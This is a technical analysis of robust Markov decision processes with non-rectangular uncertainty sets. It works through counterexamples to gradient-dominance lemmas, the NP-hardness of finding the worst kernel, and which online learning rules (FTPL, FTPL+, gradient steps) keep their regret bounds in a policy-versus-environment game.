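f(x) − min f ≤ K · max over x̄ ∈ 𝒳 of ⟨x − x̄, ∇f(x)⟩.

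The right-hand side is K times the largest decrease that the gradient predicts for any move within the set. This is zero at a stationary point, so every stationary point is a global minimum. If f is also smooth and the step size β is small enough, the error after N steps is at most √(2D²K²Δ/(βN)), where D is the diameter of the set and Δ is the initial error.

### Guha's gradient-dominance lemma

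In Lemma 5.5, Guha states that the return is gradient-dominated in the kernel whenever the kernel's entries are themselves the parameters and 𝒲 is convex. Let W be the current kernel, with values V and visitation distribution d, and let W* be the worst kernel, with visitation distribution d*. The proof uses an advantage function for the environment,

A(s, a, s′) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

which measures how much better the policy does by landing in s′ than it does on average from s. Under the current policy and kernel, A averages to zero at every state. Guha then argues as follows:

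1. **Write the error exactly.** The difference g(π, W) − g(π, W*) equals −1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ W*(s′|s, a) A(s, a, s′). This is the kernel's version of the performance difference lemma, a standard tool for comparing two policies.
2. **Take the worst next state.** For each state-action pair separately, replace the average of A under W* with the minimum of A over all next states. The minimum is no larger than the average, so with the minus sign the expression can only grow.
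3. **Change the weights.** Replace d* with d and multiply by the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s). This is valid because no state now makes a negative contribution.
4. **Combine the minima.** Rewrite the separate minima as one minimum over a kernel W̄ in 𝒲.
5. **Recognise the gradient.** Since A averages to zero under W, subtracting W from W̄ changes nothing. By the gradient formula, the result is the largest decrease that the gradient predicts for any move within 𝒲.
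6. **Remove d from the constant.** Every state has d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s), which gives K = 1/(1 − γ) · max over s of d*(s)/μ(s).

Step 4 does not follow from convexity. It requires 𝒲 to contain a kernel that moves to the worst next state with certainty from every state-action pair. A small ball does not contain such a kernel, even if it is rectangular. For rectangular sets, the proof is easy to repair by changing step 2 to minimise at each state over the permitted transition probabilities 𝒲ₛ instead of over all next states. The inequality still holds because W* uses permitted probabilities. In an s-rectangular set, the minimisers from different states always combine into a member of 𝒲. Li and colleagues use this version.

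Step 4 requires the environment to combine the transitions out of one state from one kernel with the transitions out of another state from a different kernel. Only a product structure guarantees that the resulting kernel stays in the uncertainty set. Convexity alone only guarantees that averages of whole kernels stay in the set.

The same gap does not arise when the policy varies and the kernel is fixed. Grand-Clément notes that the policy and the kernel play nearly symmetric roles in the return, and that the difference in difficulty comes from their domains. A policy can choose its action probabilities independently at each state, so the set of all policies is already a product across states.

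### A convex set on which descent fails

A small counterexample, not in Guha's paper, shows that the gap is more than a missing detail. From state s₀, the agent reaches s₁ with probability w; otherwise the episode ends with no reward. From s₁, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − w and 0.2 with probability w. The policy has no choices. An episode starts in s₀ with probability 0.9 and in s₁ with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The environment can choose any w in [0, 1], so the uncertainty set is a convex line segment.

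The win comes one step after s₁, so the value of s₁ is 0.9(1 − 0.8w). The value of s₀ is 0.9w times that. Weighting both by their starting probabilities gives

V(w) = 0.09 + 0.657w − 0.5832w².

| w | Return V(w) | Derivative | Descent moves w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.657 | nowhere, already at the boundary |
| 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.365 | down |
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.074 | down |
| 0.75 | 0.255 | −0.218 | up |
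| 1 | 0.164 | −0.509 | nowhere, already at the boundary |

The curve peaks at w = 0.563. With small steps, descent from any higher value of w ends at w = 1, where the return is 0.164, instead of at the minimum of 0.09 at w = 0. At w = 1, the gradient predicts no decrease for any permitted move, but the return is still 0.074 above the minimum, so no constant K can satisfy the definition of gradient dominance there. Giving the terminal states a small starting probability would only rescale V and add a constant, so the failure isn't caused by states with zero starting probability.

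The derivative at w = 1 is the sum of the effects of changing w at each state. Lowering w only at s₀ would reduce the return because fewer episodes would reach s₁, but lowering it only at s₁ would increase the return by more, because the agent would win the larger prize more often. Descent therefore keeps w at 1. Step 4 of Guha's proof assumes that the environment can use w = 0 at s₀ and w = 1 at s₁. That combination would reduce the return to 0.018, but it is only in the rectangular hull, not in the uncertainty set itself.

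An environment player that stops at w = 1 is 0.074 away from a best response, no matter how many descent steps it takes. Guha's convergence bound for the whole training scheme includes a term for the environment player's search error, which is supposed to shrink as the number of descent steps grows. For convex sets in general, this error may not shrink at all, although the regret inequality still holds.

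Restarting the search from random points helps in this example. About 44 percent of uniformly drawn starting points lead to the wrong end, so five independent starts all fail with probability 1.6 percent. A grid is even safer. Because the derivative never exceeds 0.657 in size, evaluating the return at 101 evenly spaced values of w finds the minimum return to within 0.0033. Both methods are practical for one or two simulator parameters, but a grid of the same fineness over q parameters has 101^q points.

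Guha's experiments could easily have failed to reveal the problem. The uncertainty sets were non-rectangular, and the measured worst-case returns improved at about the predicted rate. But those returns were computed with a local solver, which could have failed to find a lower minimum. The sets were also fairly small, and over a small enough set the return is nearly linear in the kernel, so bad stationary points are unlikely.

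### Why no general method is efficient

Other algorithms also face this difficulty on larger problems. Li and colleagues restate a theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues that deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case cost exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a non-rectangular convex polyhedron (a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities). So unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the worst-case value to within ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ε).

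Grand-Clément gives a proof that shows where the hardness comes from, by reducing the Hamiltonian cycle problem to a search for the worst kernel. A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph is a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard. The proof treats the n vertices as states with a single action, and assigns a reward of 1 to the starting vertex and 0 to the others. The environment may choose any transition probabilities along the graph's edges, as long as the probabilities into each vertex also sum to one. This last condition links the states, so the set is convex but not rectangular.

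The worst environment keeps the agent away from the starting vertex for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities makes long-run visits equal among all the vertices that the agent keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to the start is at most n steps. Under discounting, a random time between visits is worth at least as much as a fixed time with the same average. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this value only if the agent always comes back after exactly n steps, which requires the graph to have a Hamiltonian cycle. With four vertices and γ = 0.9, the worst return is 2.91 if there is such a cycle and higher if there is not. An algorithm that always finds the worst kernel could therefore determine whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

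The counterexample above refutes Lemma 5.5. The theorem alone does not, because the running time of projected gradient descent grows polynomially in 1/ε, not in log(1/ε). Kumar and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard even to approximate, which would also rule out an efficient method whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

The repaired lemma holds for rectangular sets, but dynamic programming already solves the problem for those sets. Gradient descent may still be worth using on large problems. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which it was faster than dynamic programming, although its proven rate is slower.

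### Random search and conservative updates

Li and colleagues offer two methods for finding the worst kernel in a general convex set. One finds it but can take extremely long, while the other is much faster but may miss it. They work with costs, which the environment maximises, but the descriptions below use returns.

At each iteration, projected Langevin dynamics takes a gradient descent step in the parameters, adds Gaussian noise and projects the result back onto the permitted set. After many iterations, the parameters are approximately a random draw from a distribution with density proportional to exp(−βg), where β now controls the amount of noise. A larger β means less noise and puts more of the probability near the global minimum of g.

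In the counterexample, β = 50 would put about 97 percent of the probability near w = 0 and nearly all the rest near w = 1. But a search that starts at w = 1 has to cross the peak at w = 0.563, where the density is about 260 times lower than at w = 1. Raising β makes the final answer more reliable but slows the crossing. With q parameters, the number of iterations that Li and colleagues prove sufficient grows exponentially in a power of q, and faster than 1/ε⁴ as the error tolerance ε shrinks. Their guarantee also concerns the expected return of the kernel that the algorithm outputs. For a single run, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the error is below ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

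The faster method is conservative policy iteration, named after an algorithm for ordinary MDPs. Each iteration finds the kernel in 𝒲 that is worst according to the current gradient and moves the current kernel part of the way towards it. No projection is needed because the new kernel is an average of two members of a convex set. The algorithm stops when the predicted decrease is at most ε. For costs between 0 and 1, this takes at most 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) iterations. The bound is loose in practice. For example, it is 65 million iterations at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

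The kernel that the algorithm returns is only approximately stationary, so Li and colleagues bound its error in terms of how far 𝒲 is from being rectangular. At a given kernel, they compare the largest decrease that the gradient predicts for a move within the s-rectangular hull with the largest it predicts for a move within 𝒲. The degree of non-rectangularity, δ_𝒫, is the largest such difference over all the kernels in 𝒲. They also define δ_d as the largest ratio between the visitation frequencies of any state under two kernels in the hull. If the policy can get from every state to every other under every kernel in the hull, the error is at most

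δ_d (2ε + δ_𝒫).

If the set is s-rectangular, δ_𝒫 is zero and the algorithm finds the worst kernel to any desired accuracy. Otherwise, part of the error bound remains no matter how long the algorithm runs.

The counterexample does not satisfy the reachability condition because its episodes end, but the same calculation applies to the two states where w matters. At w = 1, the gradient predicts a decrease of 0.146 within the hull and none within 𝒲. The bound on the error is therefore 0.146, and the true error is 0.074. At w = 0, the true minimum, the bound is still 0.072.

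The bound is loose at w = 0 because the proof compares the algorithm's answer with the worst kernel in the hull, not the worst kernel in 𝒲. A modeller who can solve the hull by dynamic programming can make that comparison directly. The policy's robust value over 𝒲 must lie between its robust value over the hull and its return under the worst kernel found so far. In the example, the range is 0.018 to 0.164 if the search ends at w = 1, and 0.018 to 0.09 if it ends at w = 0. If the range is wide, either the search or the hull is inadequate, but the modeller can't tell which from the range alone.

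### Norm balls with a shared budget

Although the general problem is hard, particular non-rectangular sets may still allow efficient methods. Kumar and colleagues study kernels within a distance β of the estimate Ŵ, where β is a radius, not the step size or noise setting above. They measure distance by an L_p norm over the whole kernel, so the environment has one budget for all its changes, much as in Guha's grid world.

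The problem of finding the worst environment has two steps. The environment first distributes its budget over the state-action pairs, then finds the worst kernel given each pair's share. Once the shares are fixed, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. The original set is the union of these rectangular sets over all ways to distribute the budget.

Earlier work had shown that, in the worst kernel of such a rectangular set, the row for the pair (s, a) is Ŵ(·|s, a) − b(s, a)k. Here b(s, a) is the pair's share of the budget, and k is a vector of changes, one for each next state, that sum to zero. The same k applies to every pair, so the environment chooses only b and k instead of a whole kernel.

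The reduction in return for a given b and k is a fraction. The numerator multiplies the value that the shift k removes by the amount of budget that the policy expects to meet on its path. The denominator corrects for the fact that the shift also changes where the policy goes. To find the largest fraction, Kumar and colleagues use binary search. For a trial value λ, they check whether any choice of b and k makes the numerator exceed λ times the denominator. If so, the largest fraction is above λ, and otherwise it is at most λ. Each check halves the remaining range. (The inequality in their Lemma 3.5 points the wrong way, but their algorithm uses the correct direction.)

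Each check still requires an optimisation over b, whose difficulty depends on the norm. For p = 2, the task is to maximise the length of the vector Ab over non-negative b of limited length, where A is a matrix that depends on λ. The paper's method computes the eigenvectors of AᵀA, sets their negative entries to zero and keeps the most promising candidate. This takes time of order S³A³ for S states and A actions, but it may not find the maximum. In the paper's experiments, the method found much larger reductions in return than random sampling did in the same time. A general-purpose local solver did slightly better on average, although it sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. If the check misses the maximum, the algorithm can underestimate the reduction and so overstate the policy's robust value.

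The case p = 1 is easier. *Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for it. This is possible because the quantity to maximise is convex in b, and a convex function over all ways of dividing a fixed total reaches its maximum when all of it goes to one entry. The environment therefore does best by putting its whole budget on one state-action pair, so a solver can try each pair in turn.

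These results require a radius so small that no permitted change makes a probability negative. If Ŵ contains a zero, which happens whenever some transition is impossible, no positive radius satisfies this condition. Even without zeros, the smallest probability in each row for a 25-state grid world is at most 0.04, which limits the ℓ₁ radius to 0.08. The smallest radius in Guha's experiments was 0.1, so the results do not cover any of the sets used there.

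### From the worst kernel to a robust policy

Li and colleagues also combine the search for the worst kernel with policy updates, using an actor-critic algorithm. The critic finds a nearly worst kernel for the current policy, and the actor then takes one projected gradient step in that environment. The algorithm reaches a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best after on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations. This holds for any convex uncertainty set, provided that every policy can reach every state from every other under every permitted kernel.

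This rate counts only the actor's steps. The proof requires the critic's error to be of order ε², so finding a policy within 0.1 of the optimum requires worst kernels accurate to about 0.01, up to constants. Conservative policy iteration cannot guarantee that accuracy when δ_𝒫 is large. Langevin dynamics can, but its running time is exponential in the number of uncertain parameters, and the algorithm must rerun it for every policy update.

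## Choosing an online learning rule for each player

Either player in Guha's Algorithm 1 can use any learning rule, but whether a rule's regret bound holds depends on whether the player's losses are convex and what information it has when it moves.

The table lists the main rules, where fₜ is the player's loss in round t, x is its choice, and α is the error of the optimisation oracle. The noise σ is a random vector with one entry per parameter, each drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η. The bounds for the perturbed rules leave out constant factors.

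| Rule | Choice in round t | What the player must know | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | Step against the gradient of fₜ₋₁, then project | Last gradient | GD/√T, convex losses only |
| Entropy mirror step | Multiply each probability by exp(−β × its last loss), then rescale | Last loss of each of n actions | √(ln n / T), linear losses only |
| FTPL | Minimise f₁ + … + fₜ₋₁ − ⟨σ, x⟩ | All earlier losses | ηd²DL² + dD/(ηT) + α |
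| Optimistic FTPL | Minimise f₁ + … + fₜ₋₁ + mₜ − ⟨σ, x⟩ | Earlier losses and a guess mₜ | ηd²D × (average of Lₜ²) + dD/(ηT) + α |
| Best response | Minimise fₜ | Current loss | α |
| FTPL+ | Minimise f₁ + … + fₜ − ⟨σ, x⟩ | All losses, including the current one | dD/(ηT) + α |

In the last four rows, d is the number of parameters and D is the most that any one parameter can vary. L is the Lipschitz constant of the losses, so if the parameters change by a total of δ, the loss changes by at most Lδ. Lₜ is the Lipschitz constant of the error of the guess, fₜ − mₜ.

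### Gradient and mirror steps

Wang and colleagues write the first two rules as a single update, called mirror descent. The new choice minimises the last loss plus 1/β times a measure of distance from the previous choice. Using a linear approximation of the loss and half the squared Euclidean distance gives a projected gradient step of size β. Using relative entropy as the distance measure instead gives the multiplicative rule in the second row.

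The entropy version suits a player with many actions. If each action's loss lies between −1 and 1, the player's total regret over T rounds with n actions is at most about √(T ln n). *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) derives this bound from the range of the entropy. With 100 actions, √(ln n) is about 2.1. The corresponding factor for gradient steps, GD, can reach about 14, because a loss vector can have length 10 and two probability vectors can be √2 apart.

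Both rules are deterministic, but the policies they produce can choose actions randomly. The environment player sees the probability of each action and fixes the kernel before the policy samples an action, so it cannot react to the sampled action.

### Why non-convex losses call for noise

A deterministic rule is predictable, and with non-convex losses an opponent can exploit this in every round. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) prove this in *Online Non-Convex Learning* with a simple example. The player chooses a point between −1 and 1. The opponent predicts the choice and centers a tent-shaped loss on it, with height ½ at the center and falling to zero at a distance of ½ on either side. The player therefore loses ½ every round. Each tent has an area of at most ¼ over an interval of length 2, so the loss averaged over all points is at most ⅛ per round, and some fixed point does at least that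 well over the whole game. The player's average regret per round is therefore at least ⅜, however long the game lasts.

Convex losses cannot have such tents. If a convex loss is high at the player's point and low elsewhere, the player can reduce it by moving against the gradient. The player can also replace a random choice with its average, because the loss at the average is never higher than the expected loss of the random choice. With a tent, the average of two low-loss points on either side may fall at the peak.

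Penalising large parameters, the standard way to stabilise a learner with convex losses, does not help either. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a single rectified linear unit, which outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If the input is positive, the loss is the same at a weight of −0.000001 as at −1, so pulling the weight towards zero does not stop it from changing sign from one round to the next.

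### Follow the perturbed leader

FTPL subtracts a random linear function ⟨σ, x⟩ from the sum of past losses and uses the oracle to minimise the result. Its regret has two sources. Each round, the player has to choose before seeing fₜ, which adds at most L times the distance between its choice and the one it would have made a round later with the same noise. The noise also distorts the choices, which adds about dD/η over the whole game.

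The proof that consecutive choices stay close is easiest to follow with one parameter, the case that Agarwal and colleagues treat first:

1. Let x(σ) be the minimiser before fₜ arrives and x′(σ) the minimiser afterwards. Raising σ tilts the objective in favour of larger x.
2. Raising σ by 2L outweighs anything that one loss with Lipschitz constant L can do. Both x(σ + 2L) and x′(σ + 2L) are therefore at least as large as both x(σ) and x′(σ).
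3. Exponential noise is memoryless: given that σ exceeds 2L, it has the same distribution as a fresh draw plus 2L. The probability that it does not exceed 2L is at most 2ηL.
4. The expected distance between x and x′ is therefore at most 2ηLD.

With one parameter, the average regret is then at most 2ηL²D + D/(ηT), plus the oracle's error. A smaller η means more noise, which reduces the first term and increases the second. With d parameters, the proof varies one entry of σ at a time. Agarwal and colleagues obtained an average regret of order T^(−1/3) this way. Suggala and Netrapalli improved it to order 1/√T with a finer comparison of the two minimisers, bounding the expected distance between them by 125ηLd²D. Choosing η = 1/(L√(dT)) gives an average regret of order d^(3/2)DL/√T.

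The constants make this bound weak even for small MDPs. A policy for a grid with 25 states and four actions has 100 parameters. With the best choice of η, the explicit bound is about 22,000L/√T. But the action probabilities of any two policies differ by at most 2 in total at each state, or 50 across the grid, so the regret cannot exceed 50L. The FTPL bound improves on this only after about 200,000 rounds.

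The oracle also has to be very accurate. To preserve the rate, its error α in minimising the whole sum of past losses must be of order 1/√T. For 10,000 rounds, that is an error of about 0.01 in the sum, or one part in a million per round. Guha proposes to compute the policy player's minimiser by gradient ascent, which requires further conditions.

Setting η as above requires knowing T in advance. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2026), in *From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex*, instead choose the noise scale in each round from the curvature of the losses so far. Without curvature, the scale grows like √t and total regret is still of order √T. If the summed losses are strongly convex with curvature proportional to the number of rounds, and the oracle is accurate enough, total regret falls to order log T. Their main application is a non-convex loss plus a strongly convex penalty. Guha's variant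 of the robust problem that subtracts ‖π‖² from the return has this form, although the penalty may be too weak to make the sum convex.

### Guessing the next loss

Optimistic FTPL adds a guess mₜ of the next loss to the sum of past losses. The error of the guess replaces the loss in the first term of the regret bound, so a player that guesses well needs less noise. A simple guess is the previous loss, which works if the opponent changes slowly.

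Using the previous loss as the guess can be worse than making no guess when the environment player makes best responses. In the two-action example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability w, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1 − w. The slope of the return in the policy's parameter p is therefore 3w − 2. A best response is usually w = 0 or w = 1, where the slope is −2 or 1. When w switches between these values, the slope of the previous loss is off by 3, whereas L is 2 without a guess.

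Optimism is more useful when both players adopt it. In their 2020 paper, Suggala and Netrapalli prove a tighter regret bound with an extra negative term, whose size grows with how far the player's own distribution of choices moves. One player's movement causes the other's prediction error, so in a smooth game the negative term in one player's bound largely cancels the prediction-error term in the other's.

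### Rules that know the current loss

The environment player can use rules that the policy player cannot, such as best response. Best response has regret at most α, the oracle's error, because each reply is within α of the best one for its round. This bound requires neither convexity nor noise, and it holds however the policy player chooses its policies.

FTPL+ is FTPL with the current loss included in the sum. Without noise, this rule also has no positive regret, by induction. Suppose the choices up to round t − 1 lost no more in total than any fixed choice, including xₜ, would have lost in those rounds. The player chooses xₜ in round t, so its total loss over all t rounds is at most that of xₜ, which is by definition the best fixed choice for those rounds. Noise adds dD/(ηT) to the regret, but the player no longer incurs regret from choosing before it sees the current loss.

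For the environment player alone, FTPL+ is therefore worse than a best response. Guha includes it because it is steadier. The current policy is only one of t terms in the sum, so it has little influence on the kernel.

### What the FTPL bound assumes about the opponent

Suggala and Netrapalli prove their 2019 bound for an opponent that fixes all the losses in advance, then use a reduction to extend it to one whose loss in round t depends on the earlier choices x₁, …, xₜ₋₁. Agarwal and colleagues make the same reduction. Charikar and colleagues state the condition most directly, requiring that in round t both sides use only the history up to round t − 1.

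The extension works because Pₜ, the distribution of the next choice, depends only on earlier losses, so an opponent may know it exactly. The bound still limits the regret of the average loss over Pₜ for any sequence of losses. The player's actual loss has the same expectation as this average if the opponent chose fₜ without seeing the draw from Pₜ, but it can be much higher if the opponent saw the draw.

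Guha's main algorithm uses FTPL for the policy player and a best response for the environment player, which receives the drawn policy πₜ and minimises that policy's return. The convergence proof still applies the FTPL bound to the policy player. This step is invalid, and the two-action example shows that the conclusion can also be false.

### How the environment defeats every draw

In the two-action example the return is linear in p, the probability of action 1, so FTPL minimises a straight line in every round. The minimum lies at an end of the interval, so every draw is either p = 1 or p = 0, a policy that always takes the same action. The environment player sees which one and replies:

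| Policy drawn | Reply | Return | Action 1 would have earned | Action 2 would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always action 2 | w = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy player never earns any reward. Each time it draws action 1, action 2's total past reward rises by 2, and each time it draws action 2, action 1's total rises by 1. FTPL tends to draw the action with the higher total, which keeps the totals close, to within the size of the noise. This requires drawing action 2 twice as often as action 1, so play settles at one third action 1 and two thirds action 2.

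A mixture of these policies takes action 1 with probability ⅓. In its worst environment, w = 1, it earns ⅓. The best robust value is ⅔, attained at p = ⅔, so the mixture guarantees only half of the best robust value.

The average return A is 0 and the mixture's robust value M is ⅓, so the environment player's regret is 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. The environments average w = ⅔, where every policy earns ⅔, so the policy player's regret is ⅔ − 0 = ⅔. The regrets sum to ⅓, which equals the shortfall of ⅔ − ⅓, so the regret inequality holds with equality.

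More rounds do not help. With T = 10,000 and η = 1/(L√(dT)) = 0.005, action 1's share settles at about 0.34. The policy player's regret is about 0.68, whereas the one-parameter FTPL bound would limit it to 0.06. A second policy drawn from the same distribution but hidden from the environment player would have earned about ⅔ per round against the same kernels, and FTPL's bound holds for that hidden draw.

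The example satisfies all the assumptions of Guha's Theorem 5.1, which predicts that the shortfall goes to zero when the oracles are exact. The uncertainty set is convex, and it is s-rectangular because only the start state has uncertain transitions, so the failure is separate from the gap in the gradient-dominance lemma. The failure occurs even though both players' losses are linear, and therefore convex.

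Guha's grid-world tests used this pairing, and the policies still improved. If one policy is best under every kernel in the set, FTPL soon draws it in almost every round, so seeing the draw gives the environment player no advantage. The sets in those tests were fairly small, which may be why the problem did not appear.

### Answering the average of many draws

One repair is to let the environment player reply to the distribution Pₜ instead of a single draw, by choosing the kernel with the lowest average return over the policies FTPL might have drawn. The FTPL bound still holds, and the reply is still a best response, so both regrets are small. The regret inequality then applies to a mixture that picks a round at random and draws a policy from that round's distribution. In the two-action example, with the same settings as before, this mixture guarantees 0.664 after 10,000 rounds.

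In practice, one estimates Pₜ from m independent draws. Suggala and Netrapalli's 2020 algorithm for minimax games does this for both players. Each player solves m perturbed problems in parallel and plays the whole collection of solutions, with m equal to the number of rounds. Both players choose at the same time, using optimistic FTPL. Having one player best-respond to the other's collection is therefore a variation on the method, and this variation adds a sampling error.

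In the two-action example, one can calculate the effect of m. The environment player chooses w = 0 when more than two thirds of the m draws are action 1, and w = 1 otherwise. The totals of the two actions stay close only if the environment player chooses w = 0 in a third of the rounds. This condition determines the long-run probability of drawing action 1, which is also the mixture's robust value.

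| Draws per round, m | Long-run robust value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.67 |

The shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The extra draws can run in parallel, but they make the environment player's problem harder because it has to find one kernel that is worst for m policies together. The certificate requires the same kind of search for M policies.

### Using a deterministic rule

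If the losses are convex, the policy player can avoid random draws by taking projected gradient steps. With a suitable step size, its shortfall after T rounds is at most GD/√T, even if the environment player sees every choice. In the two-action example, G is 2 and D is 1, so the shortfall is at most 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. Gradient steps change p gradually and can keep it near ⅔, whereas FTPL can only switch p between 0 and 1.

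The return is linear in the policy whenever the policy's choices do not affect how often it reaches later decisions. This holds in the three-state example because every path returns to the start after two steps. In most MDPs, an early action changes which decisions come later, so the bound no longer applies. Gradient steps may still work well there, but a guarantee has to come from another property of the problem or from regrets measured after training.

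### Whether FTPL+ avoids the problem

With FTPL+, the environment player still sees the drawn policy, but its choice of kernel depends only weakly on it. In round t, it chooses the kernel that ordinary FTPL would choose in round t+1 with the same noise. By the stability bound, the current policy therefore moves the kernel by at most 125ηLd²D in expectation, with the environment player's constants. The policy player's expected loss rises by an amount of order ηd²DL² per round. With η of order 1/√T, this extra loss shrinks at the same rate as the FTPL bound.

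Pairing FTPL with FTPL+ therefore avoids the failure. In the two-action example with η = 0.005, the policy player's draw changes the probability that w = 0 by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both regrets go to zero, so the mixture's robust value approaches ⅔. The two players must draw their noise separately, because shared noise would link the kernel to the drawn policy. In Guha's Algorithm 5, which uses FTPL+, the same symbol denotes both noise vectors.

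Algorithm 5 pairs FTPL+ with optimistic FTPL to seek a faster rate, using the previous loss as the guess, which is accurate if the kernel changes little between rounds. The faster rate is unproved for this algorithm, because the stability bound compares two rounds that use the same noise vector and Algorithm 5 draws a new one every round. Suppose the environment player chooses w = 0 with probability ⅓ each time. With fresh noise, w then differs from its previous value in four rounds out of nine on average, however small η is. Reusing one noise vector would remove these jumps, but the policies would then depend on that vector, which the stability bound assumes they do not. Suggala and Netrapalli's 2020 method avoids the difficulty because each player responds to the other's whole collection of draws, which changes slowly even when single draws do not.

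### Comparing the pairings

| Policy player | Environment player | Does the policy player's regret bound hold? | Environment player's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or mirror step | Best response | Yes, if the return is concave in the policy | Worst kernel for one policy |
| FTPL | Best response to the draw | No | Worst kernel for one policy |
| FTPL | Best response to m draws | Yes, with a sampling error | Worst kernel for m policies together |
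| FTPL | FTPL | Yes | Worst kernel for all earlier policies, plus noise |
| FTPL | FTPL+ | Yes, with an extra term of order η | Worst kernel for all policies so far, plus noise |

Agarwal and colleagues analyse the fourth pairing, in which neither player sees the other's current move. Neither player has the advantage of moving second, but the analysis needs no new argument about what each player knows.

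On a rectangular set, dynamic programming can solve the environment player's problem for only the first two pairings in the table. The first has a valid guarantee only for a restricted class of MDPs, and the second has none. The other three have valid regret bounds for non-convex losses, but they assume an oracle that can optimise over many policies or many kernels at once.

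## Updating the policy by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent finds the best policy for one fixed environment, even though the return is not concave in the policy. But in every round, FTPL must find the single policy with the highest total return over all the environments so far. Gradient ascent can stop at a bad policy on this problem, and no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

### One fixed environment

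Let V and Q be the values of the current policy π. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the gain from taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. The performance difference lemma gives the exact change in return from switching to another policy π′:

g(π′, W) − g(π, W) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a),

where d′ is the visitation distribution of π′. To see why, let π′ run, and compare each step with what π would have expected from the same state. The difference is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Over a whole run the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves the return of π′ minus the return of π.

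The gradient at π predicts the same sum, but with the current policy's visitation distribution d in place of d′. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, use this likeness to prove gradient dominance, following earlier work on ordinary MDPs:

1. Let π′ be an optimal policy with visitation distribution d*. At each state, replace its average advantage with the advantage of the best action there. The sum can only grow.
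2. The best advantage at a state is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under π. It is therefore safe to replace d* with d and multiply by the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s).
3. A policy can take the best action at every state at once, so what remains is that ratio times the largest increase that the gradient predicts.
4. As in the kernel's case, d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s) at every state, which gives the constant K = 1/(1 − γ) · max over s of d*(s)/μ(s).

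If the gradient predicts no improvement from any change, the policy is therefore optimal.

The ratio d*(s)/μ(s) measures the mismatch between where the optimal policy goes and where episodes start. For example, suppose there are two decision states and no discounting. In environment 1, action a in s₁ leads to s₂, action a in s₂ earns 1, and action b ends the episode with nothing in either state. Episodes start in s₁ with probability 0.9 and in s₂ with probability 0.1. Always taking b earns 0, and always taking a earns 1. But at "always b", the predicted gain from the gradient for switching to "always a" is only 0.1, because "always b" reaches s₂ only when an episode starts there. "Always a" visits s₂ ten times as often, so K must be at least 10. Gradient ascent still succeeds because it first makes a more likely in s₂, which then makes a worthwhile in s₁ too.

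If no episode started in s₂, the gradient at "always b" would be zero and ascent would never leave that policy. Guha's grid-world episodes all start in one corner, which makes K infinite by this formula. Ascent can still work there because random transitions take the agent to other states, but the stated bound does not explain why.

### The sum over past environments

Environment 2 rewards the opposite choices. Action b in s₁ leads to s₂, action b in s₂ earns a reward of 1 with probability ½, and action a ends the episode with no reward. Let p and q be the probabilities of taking a in s₁ and s₂. If every episode started in s₁, the expected reward would be pq in environment 1 and 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q) in environment 2.

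The total return is 0.5 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1. Ascent can still stop at p = q = 0, because raising either probability alone from there lowers the total return by half the increase. Starting a tenth of the episodes in s₂, as above, does not help. The slopes at p = q = 0 are then −0.45 in p and −0.4 in q, and the total returns at both points are unchanged. With small steps, about 20 percent of uniformly drawn starting points lead to p = q = 0. Ascent works in each environment separately, so the failure comes from adding their returns.

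This contradicts Guha's Lemma 5.4, which states that the summed return, with FTPL's noise included, is gradient-dominated. The proof applies the performance difference lemma to each environment and adds the results. Each environment should have its own visitation distribution, because the same policy visits different states in different environments. From the first line of the argument for the policy player, however, Guha writes a single distribution for all of them. With a common distribution, one could add up the advantages at each state and choose the action with the best total. With separate ones, the total depends on which policy supplies the visits. For action a in s₂, measured from "always b", the numbers are:

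| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a in s₂ | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Visits to s₂ under "always a" | 1 | 0.1 | |
| Advantage times these visits | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Visits to s₂ under "always b" | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Advantage times these visits | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The true benefit of a in s₂ is positive, but the gradient at "always b" has the opposite sign because it weights the environments by that policy's visits, so no positive constant can turn one into the other. Without the noise, the lemma would hold if the environments differed only in their rewards, because the visits would then be the same in all of them and the sum would behave like a single MDP with the rewards added together.

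FTPL's noise seldom gets gradient ascent away from "always b". Suppose a run has 10,000 rounds, half of them in each environment. The objective's slopes at "always b" are then −2,250 and −2,000, while the usual setting of FTPL draws noise with a mean of 200 per parameter. Only about one draw in 34,000 changes the slopes enough for gradient ascent to leave that policy.

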